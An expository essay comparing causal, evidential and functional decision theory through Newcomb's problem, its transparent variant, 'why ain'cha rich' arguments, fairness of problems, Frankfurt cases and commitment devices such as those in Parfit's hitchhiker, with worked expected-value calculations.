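# Comparing causal and evidential decision theory fairly: commitment devices, self-blinding and equal options

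## The two theories and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know what her options will lead to. Most decision theorists agree that she should take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent holds fixed the probabilities of everything her choice cannot causally affect. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she uses the probabilities she would have if she learned that she had chosen that option.

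In ordinary life the two theories almost always lead to the same act, so philosophers have argued about them mostly through unusual cases, especially Newcomb's problem, in which an agent picks boxes whose contents depend on an earlier prediction of her pick. Followers of EDT leave with far more money, on average, than followers of CDT. Some philosophers take this as good evidence for EDT, while others think the two groups never had the same options. Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

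### What a decision problem is

Christopher Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, defines a decision problem as a bundle of three things: the agent's current credences, her utilities, and the acts available to her. A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how much she values an outcome. In the cases below utilities are simply dollars, so the agent cares about nothing else and a second million is worth as much to her as the first. (Few real people are like that. As Neal points out, one could adjust the sums of money to suit someone who isn't.)

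Changing an agent's beliefs, tastes or options changes the decision problem, though a difference in options is easy to overlook. Suppose two gamblers with the same beliefs and tastes play identical slot machines, but the casino lets one of them sell her turn before she pulls the lever. If she goes home richer, the reason may be the extra option and not the decision theory she follows. Meacham likewise treats the ability to commit oneself in advance as additional acts available to the agent.

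Changing someone's credences also changes their decision problem. If two people face the same boxes, rules and prizes, but only one has looked inside the boxes, they face different decision problems.

### The two formulas

Write A for an option and K for a circumstance, meaning a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. She has no control over which K holds. The two theories then assign values to A as follows:

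EDT: value of A = Σ P(K | A) × V(A and K)

CDT: value of A = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

The sign Σ means "add up over every K". V(A and K) is the value to the agent, here in dollars, of doing A in circumstance K. P(K) is her credence that K holds. P(K | A), read "the probability of K given A", is the credence she would have in K if she learned that she was doing A. Under each theory, she takes the option with the highest total.

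The formulas differ in a single term. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) write in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that EDT credits an act with both the good it causes and the good it indicates, while CDT credits it only with the good it causes. The CDT formula is the one David Lewis published in 1981. Other causal theorists have written it differently, but Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows that the main versions give the same values under fairly mild assumptions.

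An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows what counts as a K. A student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as a circumstance, when passing depends on whether she studies. A proper K would be something like "this exam is one she would pass if she studied and fail if she didn't". If her decision to study is no evidence about what sort of exam it is, then P(K | A) equals P(K), the two formulas give the same number, and CDT and EDT agree that she should study. The two theories can disagree only when an act is evidence about something it does not affect.

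### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case with that feature, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this except which forecast the predictor made, and nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box.

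| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor is 90% reliable, meaning it foresaw the choices of 90% of the people who take one box and 90% of those who take both. A high overall success rate would not be enough. If 95 people in 100 took both boxes, a predictor who always forecast "both" would be right 95% of the time with no skill, and every one-boxer would find an empty box. Neal makes the equal rate for both groups a condition of the problem, and also requires that nothing the agent knows while deliberating should change how accurate she takes the forecast to be, given her choice.

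There are two circumstances, full and empty. For a follower of EDT, one-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full and two-boxing is strong evidence that it is empty:

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So she takes one box. With these prizes, one-boxing is better under EDT whenever the predictor's reliability is above 50.05%, a threshold far below 90%.

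A follower of CDT starts from her credence that the box is full, whatever it happens to be. Call it p. Her act cannot alter the contents, so she uses the same p for both options:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p. The table also shows this, since each amount in the lower row is $1,000 more than the one above it.

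An agent who expects to two-box should doubt that the million is there, but the formula can allow for this and still use the same p for both options. Dmitri Gallow works through a version with a 51% reliable predictor in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. With the figures used here, if b is the agent's credence that she will take both boxes, her credence that the opaque box is full is 0.9 − 0.8b. If she is sure she will one-box, CDT assigns $900,000 to taking one box and $901,000 to taking both. If she is sure she will two-box, the values are $100,000 and $101,000. Both values fall as b rises, but they always differ by $1,000. In effect, a follower of EDT compares the $900,000 from the first case with the $101,000 from the second, while a follower of CDT only compares values within the same case.

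Some defenders of EDT deny that it leads to one-boxing. They argue that an agent will notice which way she is leaning before she decides (the literature calls this a "tickle"). From that leaning she can already infer what the predictor probably saw, so her choice gives her no further evidence and she may as well take the extra $1,000. Gallow replies that people don't always have such access to their own minds, and that an agent who knows her beliefs and desires may still not know what choice they will lead to. The reply seems right for the standard problem. Neal's second condition stipulates that there is no telltale leaning, and where it holds, EDT favours one box.

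The two EDT values are also what people in each group would win on average. Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, illustrates this with two agents who play once a month for many months. Each time, they believe the choice is a one-off and have forgotten the earlier rounds. The one-boxer averages $900,000 a round. The two-boxer averages $101,000, but nine times in ten she gets only $1,000. The occasional misprediction, worth $1,001,000, raises her average.

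### When the agent can see inside

In Transparent Newcomb, the predictor, options and prizes are as before, but both boxes are see-through, so the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two of the founders of CDT, discussed a version of the case in 1978.

A follower of CDT still two-boxes after seeing inside the box. Seeing inside only sets p to 1 or 0, and two-boxing was already $1,000 better at every p.

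A follower of EDT chooses differently once she can see inside the box. If she sees the million, her credence that the box is full is 1, even on the supposition that she takes both boxes. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 to her, and taking both is worth $1,001,000. If she sees an empty box, taking it alone is worth nothing, and taking both is worth $1,000. She takes both boxes either way. Her choice is still correlated with the prediction across the whole population of players, but it no longer gives her any evidence about a box she has looked into. Neal's second condition fails here, because someone who sees the million and is about to take both boxes knows that the predictor got her wrong, however good its record.

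So the followers of both theories two-box, and the predictor foresees as much nine times in ten:

0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

Both groups average $101,000. Someone who stubbornly took only the one box, full or empty, would average $900,000, at the price of sometimes walking away from $1,000 with an empty box under her arm. (A contrarian who would take one box on seeing it empty and both on seeing it full would falsify any forecast, and Meacham notes that the case has to exclude such people.)

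Looking inside the box has cost followers of EDT $799,000 a round and followers of CDT nothing, so a follower of EDT has reason to avoid looking if the rules allow it.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), gave the best-known argument from winnings its name. Lewis was a two-boxer, and reported the taunt that one-boxers liked to aim at people like him: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Wells turns the taunt into an argument about Newcomb's problem in its original form, with the opaque box:

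1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are richer, on average, than people who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation of this difference is that it is rational to follow EDT in that problem and irrational to follow CDT.
3. Therefore, in Newcomb's problem, it is rational to follow EDT and irrational to follow CDT.

The first step follows from the description of the case, without any need for an experiment, and both camps accept it. They disagree about the second step. Causal theorists offer a rival explanation, that one-boxers had better opportunities. Wells also considers and sets aside a shorter version of the argument, with the premise that a choice is rational exactly when it has the highest expected return. "Expected return" here means the EDT value, so a causal theorist would have no reason to accept the premise.

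### A third theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Isaacs and Levinstein explain that this functional decision theory (FDT) has the same formula as CDT but differs in what it treats as outside the agent's control. FDT no longer treats a forecast based on a model of her procedure as outside her control. A follower of FDT therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and in Transparent Newcomb she leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they lack a satisfactory account of how to reason about a fixed procedure giving an output that it does not actually give.

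### What the winnings measure

Arvid Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that authors often claim one decision theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Sjölander measures performance by the average result of imposing a theory on a whole population, for instance through schooling. Stating a measure is a clear improvement, but in Newcomb's problem the result would still depend on when people learned the theory. If they learn to one-box before the predictor examines them, most will find $1 million. If they learn after the predictor has filled the boxes, everyone who would otherwise have taken both ends up $1,000 poorer. The difference comes from what was already settled when they learned the rule, so comparing two agents' winnings requires first deciding what the agents must share.

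## When two agents face the same choice

Causal theorists say that one-boxers end up richer because they were offered more money. Lewis, a two-boxer himself, replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because by the time they chose there was no million to take. The typical one-boxer chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum, while the typical two-boxer chose between nothing and $1,000 and took the larger. Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, calls this reply the opportunity defence.

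The defence needs limits, since almost anyone who does badly can blame her circumstances. Wells tries to set those limits by comparing two cases. Wealth is a good guide to how well someone chose in only one of them.

### Blue eyes and a fair coin

Bluecomb has the same boxes and prizes as Newcomb's problem, but no predictor. Instead, an observer looked at the agent yesterday and put the million in the opaque box if he judged that she had blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually collects $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually collects $1,000. Wells says only that the observer is highly reliable. If he is right 90% of the time, the average winnings are:

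| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-eyed player | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Green-eyed player | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Blue averages $900,000 and Green $101,000, the same as one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Yet Blue throws away $1,000 every month and Green could not have done better, so nobody would advise Green to copy Blue.

In Coin Toss, a box holds either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, depending on the toss of a fair coin. The agent can buy the box for $3,000 or have it for nothing. Dudley buys it every month. Half the time he gains $3,000 and half the time he loses $7,000, so he loses $2,000 on average. Watson takes the box for free. He gains $6,000 or loses $4,000, so he gains $1,000 on average. Watson is richer because he chooses better, not because he has better opportunities. Both men get the cheque equally often.

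Wells concludes from these cases that average wealth is evidence of rationality only if the agents' circumstances did not differ systematically. He uses "circumstance" for what K stands for in the formulas above. Watson and Dudley needn't get the same toss each month, as long as neither gets better tosses overall. Wells applies this to Newcomb's problem by supposing that the predictor uses a brain scan and fills the opaque box for anyone with a certain neural property, E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. E then plays the same role as blue eyes in Bluecomb.

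An evidential theorist can accept the verdict on Bluecomb and still resist the comparison with Newcomb's problem. As Wells notes, EDT recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb, because the players know their own eye colour and their choices give them no further evidence about it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know whether she has E, and her choice is strong evidence about it. Bluecomb proves that comparing players' wealth can be misleading. To show that it is also misleading in Newcomb's problem, Wells needs the further premise that an uneven spread of E spoils the comparison of wealth even when the players can't tell who has it.

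In the blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues for the causalist side that a comparison of winnings is relevant only if everyone faced the same choice. Schwarz's example is a dinner where guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while guests with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, which is no evidence for CDT, because the two groups had different menus. The principle is hard to deny, but causal and evidential theorists disagree about what makes two choices the same.

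### Three standards of sameness

Ahmed holds that two people face the same choice when they have the same information at the time of choosing. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer named Erica gives a fuller account, on which they must have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. She and Chloe, a two-boxer, have been on a game show. In an earlier round with transparent boxes, each saw that the box that might have held the million was empty. A third contestant, Fred, saw the million and took it alone, leaving $1,000 behind. He went home richer than Erica, but she doesn't accept that he chose better, because he had seen a full box and she had seen an empty one.

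Schwarz and Wells go further and require a fair comparison to equalise every relevant fact outside the agents' control, whether or not the agents know about it. In Newcomb's problem, this includes the contents of the opaque box. So someone whose box contains a million and someone whose box is empty face different choices, even if the boxes look identical.

Defenders of FDT require less than Ahmed does for two agents to face the same choice. They group together everyone who enters the same general type of situation, whatever each person then sees. By this standard Fred and Erica did face the same choice, since both walked up to a pair of transparent boxes that the same predictor had filled by the same rule. Schwarz says he isn't sure how defenders of FDT would sort situations into types in general.

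The three standards give these results with a 90% reliable predictor:

| What must be the same | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' information | One-boxers win, $900,000 to $101,000. Favours EDT and FDT. | Two-boxers win by $1,000. Favours CDT and EDT. |
| The facts outside their control | Two-boxers win by $1,000. Favours CDT. | Two-boxers win by $1,000. Favours CDT and EDT. |
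| The general type of situation | One-boxers win, $900,000 to $101,000. Favours EDT and FDT. | One-boxers win, $900,000 to $101,000. Favours FDT. |

In Newcomb's problem, everyone has the same information, so Ahmed's standard puts all the players into one group, in which one-boxers do much better. Schwarz's standard separates players with a full box from those with an empty one, and within each group the two-boxers are $1,000 better off. If the boxes are transparent, Ahmed's standard groups the players the same way as Schwarz's, because they can see which group they are in. FDT's standard still puts them all together, so it favours players who still take only one box.

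Each theory therefore comes out best, or ties for best, in both problems when its own defenders choose the standard, which is a reason to be suspicious of the whole comparison.

Ahmed's standard also has trouble with the case it is supposed to support. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, points out that in Newcomb's problem the follower of CDT thinks the opaque box is probably empty, while the follower of EDT thinks it is probably full. If the same choice requires the same probabilities, as Erica says, then the two don't face the same choice, and comparing their winnings proves nothing. Weatherson raises this because Ahmed had made the same kind of complaint about a later test by Wells, in which the players begin with different expectations about what they will do.

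An evidential theorist could reply that only the conditional probabilities need to match, such as the probability that the box is full given that she takes it alone. Followers of both theories accept the same 90% figures for these. But the EDT formula uses conditional probabilities and the CDT formula doesn't, so a causal theorist will want to know why only those need to match.

### Trouble with holding the contents fixed

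The causalist's standard also has difficulties, and Gallow's two contestants find several. Chloe first proposes that they compare their winnings over a long run in which both get a full box equally often. The box could be full 10% of the time, as a two-boxer expects, or 90% of the time, as a one-boxer expects. Two-boxing averages $1,000 more than one-boxing in either case.

Making this comparison means giving up the predictor's reliability. In the two-boxer's long run, the predictor has forecast two-boxing nine times in ten, so it would be wrong nine times in ten about someone who took one box throughout that run. Erica objects that Chloe is comparing a predictable person with an unpredictable one, which seems no fairer than comparing people with different boxes. A causal theorist may answer that the forecasts are already made, so a change of choice would make them wrong. But then the comparison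 is about what would happen if someone chose differently in fixed circumstances, and no longer about what happens to people who face a reliable predictor.

A harder case is a game with two doors, in which an 80% reliable predictor puts $100 behind whichever door it expects the player *not* to open. A player who always opens the black door averages $20, and would have averaged $80 by opening the white one in those same rounds. The same is true with the colours reversed. If an option is irrational whenever the alternative would have paid more in the same circumstances, the player has no rational option.

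After trying several repairs, Chloe gives up looking for a shared long run. She instead measures what each choice adds, meaning the difference between what the agent gets and what the other option would have given in the same circumstances. Two-boxing adds $1,000 and one-boxing loses $1,000. Each door loses $60, so either is permissible. She compares this to inherited wealth, since a large fortune doesn't make someone a wise investor if most of it came from his father.

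This link between money and rationality is coherent, but Erica shows a problem with it using two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if a 90% reliable predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. Players who take X average $10 and would have had $20 by taking Y, so they lose $10 by Chloe's measure. Players who take Y get $20, but X would have given them $90 on average, so they lose $70. Chloe's measure therefore favours X, which means she is asking people who care only about money to take the envelope that pays half as much on average, because they waste less of what was available. Erica thinks this is silly. Chloe accepts the result, and by this point she no longer thinks being rich is a sign of rationality.

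### Does the argument beg the question?

Schwarz goes further than rejecting the wealth argument for EDT. He thinks that all such arguments, for any theory, beg the question.

He starts from a betting case by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. If she hears that it will, EDT favours the Red Sox, since winning $2 is better than winning $1. If she hears that it will lose, EDT still favours the Red Sox, since losing $1 is better than losing $2. A follower of CDT, going by the teams' records, bets on the Yankees. Over many games the average results are:

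Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = a gain of $0.70

Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = a loss of $0.70

So the followers of CDT are richer here. But among people who hear the same message, those who bet on the Red Sox always do better by $1. The overall ranking reverses because people who bet on the Yankees hear the good message nine times as often. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages returns over the wrong population of acts. The second objection repeats the dispute about sameness, but now the evidential theorist complains that the richer group had luckier circumstances.

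According to Schwarz, Ahmed holds that a theory does foreseeably worse only if the agent can foresee this from the information she has when she chooses. By that measure, EDT does not do foreseeably worse in the betting case. Schwarz replies that judging a theory by expected payoff at the time of decision, calculated with conditional probabilities, only tests whether it agrees with EDT. Ahmed also objects that causal theorists have no neutral reason for grouping players by the contents of the box. Schwarz agrees, but says that Ahmed and the defenders of FDT have no neutral reason for their groupings either.

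Lewis had reached a similar view in 1981, calling the result a standoff after he failed to find a problem in which evidential theorists would have to admit defeat. He imagined that the predictor changes sides and leaves a million only for people who make whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. But once the player believes this, making that choice is strong evidence of a million, so EDT counts it as rational, which contradicts the setup. A follower of EDT can therefore never be sure, while choosing, that the predictor rewards the option she thinks irrational, whereas a follower of CDT is sure of this whenever she faces Newcomb's problem.

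Some philosophers trace the deadlock to the idea of making a difference. Both sides could accept that two people's winnings should be compared only if their circumstances match in everything except their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. If making a difference means causing, the contents of the opaque box have to match, and the wealth argument fails. If it means being evidence for, the contents may differ, and the argument succeeds. The argument can therefore persuade only someone who already rejects the causal reading, and that person has more or less given up CDT.

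I would be slow to accept Schwarz's "always", though, because Coin Toss is an exception.

Watson and Dudley have the same information and the same odds of a cheque, and they face the same type of situation, so all three standards allow the comparison. But no serious theory favours paying $3,000 for a free box, so the comparison can't decide between CDT and EDT. That would require an equally fair case in which the two theories recommend different choices. Wells later tries to construct one by adding a predictor to Coin Toss.

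### Ahmed's argument from Frankfurt cases

Ahmed also attacks the opportunity defence by drawing on a debate about free will. Many people believe that someone is responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued against this in 1969 with a story about two men, Black and Jones. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing, and will force him to do it if he seems about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never interferes. Jones seems responsible for his act, even though Black had made sure he couldn't do anything else. Philosophers call such stories Frankfurt cases.

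In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) sets aside the question of responsibility. He relies only on the common verdict that Jones could not have done otherwise, and gradually changes the story into Newcomb's problem.

1. Jones is voting in the 2008 US presidential election by pressing a button, "M" for McCain or "O" for Obama. A certain brain pattern always appears shortly before anyone decides to press "M". Black has put a chip in Jones's brain, and if it detects the pattern he will make Jones vote for Obama. The pattern never appears and Jones votes for Obama unprompted. By the common verdict, he had no opportunity to vote for McCain.
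2. Now the chip only keeps a record, and Black can't interfere. Jones does have an opportunity to vote for McCain.
3. Black can interfere again, but only with the voting machine. If the chip detects the pattern, he will reprogram the machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones has an opportunity to press "M", but none to record a vote for McCain.
4. The machine now pays out money. Pressing "O" pays $1,000 and pressing "M" pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern, Black will add $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Jones knows all this. The pattern never appears, he presses "O", and he gets $1,000.

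The last version is a Newcomb problem, with "M" as one-boxing and "O" as two-boxing. Jones has an opportunity to press "M", since nobody would stop him. He has no opportunity to press "M" without getting the million, because Black has arranged to prevent that in the same way he prevented a vote for McCain. Ahmed concludes that Jones has an opportunity to get the million, so he can't excuse getting only $1,000 by saying that he never had the chance of more.

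One might object that Jones could not have pressed "M", because the pattern that has to precede pressing it was missing. Ahmed replies that Jones could have waited and pressed it later, and that a person's own brain state doesn't obviously remove an opportunity the way an outsider's interference does. He adds that the argument still holds if the pattern is only a very reliable sign. A man in a room with a combination lock of 100 million settings has no real opportunity to leave, although he might guess the right number.

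A causal theorist's best answer is to define opportunity causally. Jones then has an opportunity to get something only if one of his options would have led to it, holding fixed everything he can't affect. The chip had detected nothing, so Black hadn't added the million, and neither button would have produced it. Ahmed concedes this. But the same definition changes the verdict on the original story. The chip had detected nothing there either, and holding that fixed, Jones would have voted for McCain if he had pressed "M". The causal theorist can therefore keep the opportunity defence only by denying that Black took away Jones's opportunity to vote for McCain.

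Ahmed's conclusion is conditional, and he leaves it to the reader which half to give up. It seems a causal theorist can give up the usual verdict on Jones in Frankfurt cases, since CDT already holds fixed what the agent can't affect and doesn't require that verdict. The argument is a bigger problem for anyone who hoped a single everyday meaning of "opportunity" would settle the matter. Ahmed then asks whether lacking an opportunity in the causal sense is enough of an excuse. He borrows a case from William MacAskill in which the opaque box may contain a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box contains a stick of gum. Ahmed is inclined to blame anyone who takes both. Many readers will share his reaction, though a committed two-boxer will again reply that leaving the gum doesn't save any children.

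### Fair problems and Newcomb's Revenge

Defenders of FDT try to settle which comparisons count by describing a class of fair problems. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory can win everywhere, since someone can always design a problem that punishes people for using it. They claim only that FDT appears superior wherever the agent has accurate beliefs and her result "depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand", and they informally call such problems fair. Newcomb's problem qualifies, on their view, because the predictor doesn't care why people take one box. If it scanned someone's brain, found that she followed CDT and punished her for that, they would agree this was unfair.

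Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Fair problem class* (2017) defines fairness slightly differently, allowing payoffs to depend on an agent's choices and policies but not directly on her algorithm. A problem that pays $10 to anyone who picks X is fair, but one that pays only those who pick X because it comes first in the alphabet is unfair.

Schwarz tests the idea of fairness in a second post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The options and the visible $1,000 are as before, but the demon has tried to predict what the agent would do in the *original* Newcomb's problem. If it predicted that she would take one box there, it left the opaque box empty. If it predicted that she would take both, it put in a million. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, as Schwarz confirms in a comment under the post. When the demon is right, people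 who would one-box in the original problem get $1,000 and people who would two-box get $1,001,000. With a 90% reliable demon, the average payoffs are $101,000 and $901,000.

Followers of FDT are one-boxers, so they do badly. By the 2017 paper's wording, the case is unfair because the payoff depends on behaviour in a different problem, so the result doesn't count. Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated a very similar case. One of their examples of an unfair problem is a mind reader who gives a million dollars to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. The wiki's wording is less clear. What someone would do in Newcomb's problem is arguably one of her policies, and the demon ignores the algorithm behind it, so on a broad reading Newcomb's Revenge is fair and FDT loses.

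Schwarz sees no difference in fairness between Newcomb's problem, where the demon favours people disposed to one-box, and Newcomb's Revenge, where it favours people disposed to two-box. But the forecast in Newcomb's problem concerns the choice the agent is making, while the forecast in Newcomb's Revenge concerns a choice she may never face. This matters a great deal to a follower of FDT, because she treats the forecast of her present choice as depending on how she now decides. It gives a follower of CDT no reason to agree that the original problem meets the definition, because in her view both boxes were full or empty before she arrived, and the payoff depends on a past forecast as well as on her behaviour.

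Rewarding behaviour is also harder to distinguish from rewarding a theory than the definition suggests. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts each player's choice by finding out which decision theory they follow. It would fill the opaque box for followers of EDT and FDT and leave it empty for followers of CDT. The payouts would be the same if it were rewarding people for their theory, so only the predictor's purpose would distinguish the fair game from the unfair one.

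Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no precise definition, and give an example that shows how hard it would be to find one. Someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, but followers of other theories may win. The game seems rigged against the FDT agent, even though the punishment depends only on what people do. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest testing a CDT agent on a corresponding game that uses a copy of that agent instead, but say they don't know how to construct such games in general.

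One commenter on Schwarz's second post defends one-boxing on practical grounds. People constantly decide whether to trust others by judging what they will do, so situations like Newcomb's problem are common, while vengeful demons are rare. If that is right, there is good reason to want to be a one-boxer before anyone has made a prediction. A causal theorist can agree, and would commit herself to one-boxing at that stage if she could.

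## Commitment devices and when each theory uses them

A commitment device fixes a later choice so that the agent cannot revise it. It is most useful when someone else acts on a forecast of that choice, as in Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a ride to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the agreement but is very good at telling when someone is lying. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver catches 99% of lies, and dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

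Suppose she gets to the city. She is safe, and paying can't make her any safer, so CDT tells her to keep the money. EDT does too. She already knows that she got the ride, so paying would be no further evidence of it. If she follows either theory and knows what it will tell her in the city, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave without her. Her average loss is:

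0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Now suppose she can sign a contract in the desert that takes the $1,000 from her bank account on arrival. Her promise is then true. If the driver recognises true promises as reliably as false ones, her average loss is:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

She signs before the driver judges her, so signing both causes the driver to trust her and is evidence that the driver will. CDT and EDT therefore use the same figures, and the contract is worth $979,010 under either theory. Topper (2020) observes in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that a follower of CDT would pay a penalty to have fewer options.

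Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is Transparent Newcomb in a different setting. The driver rescues people who will hand over $1,000 once they are safe, and the predictor gives $1 million to people who will leave $1,000 behind once they can see the million. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes in Transparent Newcomb. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect this is largely because people picture someone dying in the desert and feel that one shouldn't betray a rescuer. Neither matters to an agent who cares only about the sums above.

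### Extra options and extra willpower

Meacham separates two things that people might mean by an ability to bind oneself. The first is an extra option, like the contract. The second is willpower, the ability to make a plan and carry it out without fail. Only the extra option helps a follower of CDT or EDT do better.

Suppose the hitchhiker has perfect willpower but no contract. If she plans not to pay, her willpower makes no difference. If she plans to pay, she can carry out the plan in the city only by abandoning her theory, which recommends not paying. An agent is reflective if she follows a theory at every stage and expects to keep following it. A reflective follower of CDT or EDT knows in the desert that she won't pay, however strong her will is.

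The two senses can be hard to tell apart. Someone might resolve so firmly in the desert to pay that she could no longer refuse in the city. Meacham allows that one might describe this as an extra option in the desert. The two senses differ in whether she still has a choice when she reaches the city.

To make the first sense exact, Meacham uses decision trees, in which each point is a decision problem and each branch leading from it is an available act. The hitchhiker's tree is small, if one adds the driver's verdict as a further branching:

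- In the desert, she promises to pay.
  - The driver believes her. In the city, she can:
    - pay, and lose $1,000
    - refuse, and lose nothing
  - The driver doesn't believe her, and she loses $1,000,000.

A comprehensive strategy is a rule that picks one available act in every decision problem. For this tree, the only difference that matters is what the rule picks in the city, so there are in effect two strategies, paying and refusing. The *binding closure* of a tree is the same tree with extra acts at every point, one for each comprehensive strategy. Each extra act takes the agent straight to the outcome that someone following the strategy from that point would have reached. The hitchhiker therefore has two new options in the desert:

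- bind herself to pay, and lose $10,990 on average
- bind herself to refuse, and lose $990,000 on average

She also gets two new options in the city, but they are no different from simply paying or refusing.

An agent can bind herself in the first sense if her tree already contains all these extra acts. She can then commit to any possible plan at any point without giving anything up, whereas real devices usually require some sacrifice and cover only a few situations. Meacham also allows partial strategies, which settle some later choices and leave the others open.

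### Before and after the prediction

Even a free device doesn't help an agent who follows CDT if it arrives too late. Suppose that in Transparent Newcomb, with a 90% reliable predictor, she is offered a device that commits her to taking only one box, whatever she sees. She is reflective, so she knows that if she declines, she will look at the boxes and take both.

If the offer comes before the prediction, the contents of the box are not yet outside her control. What she can't control is how the predictor would respond to each choice, and she is 90% confident that it would respond correctly. Using the device is no evidence about how good the predictor is, so P(K | A) equals P(K) and the two formulas agree:

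Bind: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Don't bind: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

Followers of both theories use the device.

If the offer comes after the prediction but before she has seen the boxes, the choice is the original Newcomb's problem with binding in place of one-boxing, and followers of each theory choose as they usually do. A follower of CDT values binding at $1,000 less than not binding, whatever her credence p that the million is there. She refuses, and would pay up to $1,000 to stop someone from binding her. A follower of EDT accepts, because using the device is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. She still values binding at $900,000 and not binding at $101,000.

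Once she has seen the boxes, neither theory has any use for the device.

| When she gets the offer | EDT: bind / don't bind | CDT: bind / don't bind |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | $900,000 / $101,000 | $900,000 / $101,000 |
| After the prediction, before looking | $900,000 / $101,000 | $1,000 less than not binding, for every p |
| After seeing the million | $1,000,000 / $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 / $1,001,000 |
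| After seeing an empty box | $0 / $1,000 | $0 / $1,000 |

In Transparent Newcomb, followers of CDT and EDT tie at $101,000 without a commitment device and at $900,000 with one offered before the prediction. If the device is offered after the prediction but before they see what is in the boxes, followers of EDT end up $799,000 ahead, even though both groups get the same offer at the same time.

The result for EDT in the middle case holds only if the predictor took the device into account, so that the people who use the device are those the predictor expected to take one box. If the predictor only forecast what the agent would do without a device, then using one is no evidence about what is in the box. A follower of EDT would then keep her credence fixed, as a follower of CDT does, and refuse the device.

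A partial commitment can be slightly better than a full one. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, consider a 99% reliable predictor that fills the box only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing the million. Without a commitment, a follower of either theory expects about $11,000. If she can commit to one-boxing when the million is there, while staying free to take the $1,000 when it isn't, she expects $990,010. The same commitment would be a mistake in Meacham's version, where the predictor forecasts her actual choice. Her commitment would make either forecast correct, and Meacham assumes that the predictor leaves the box empty in such cases, so she would get $1,000.

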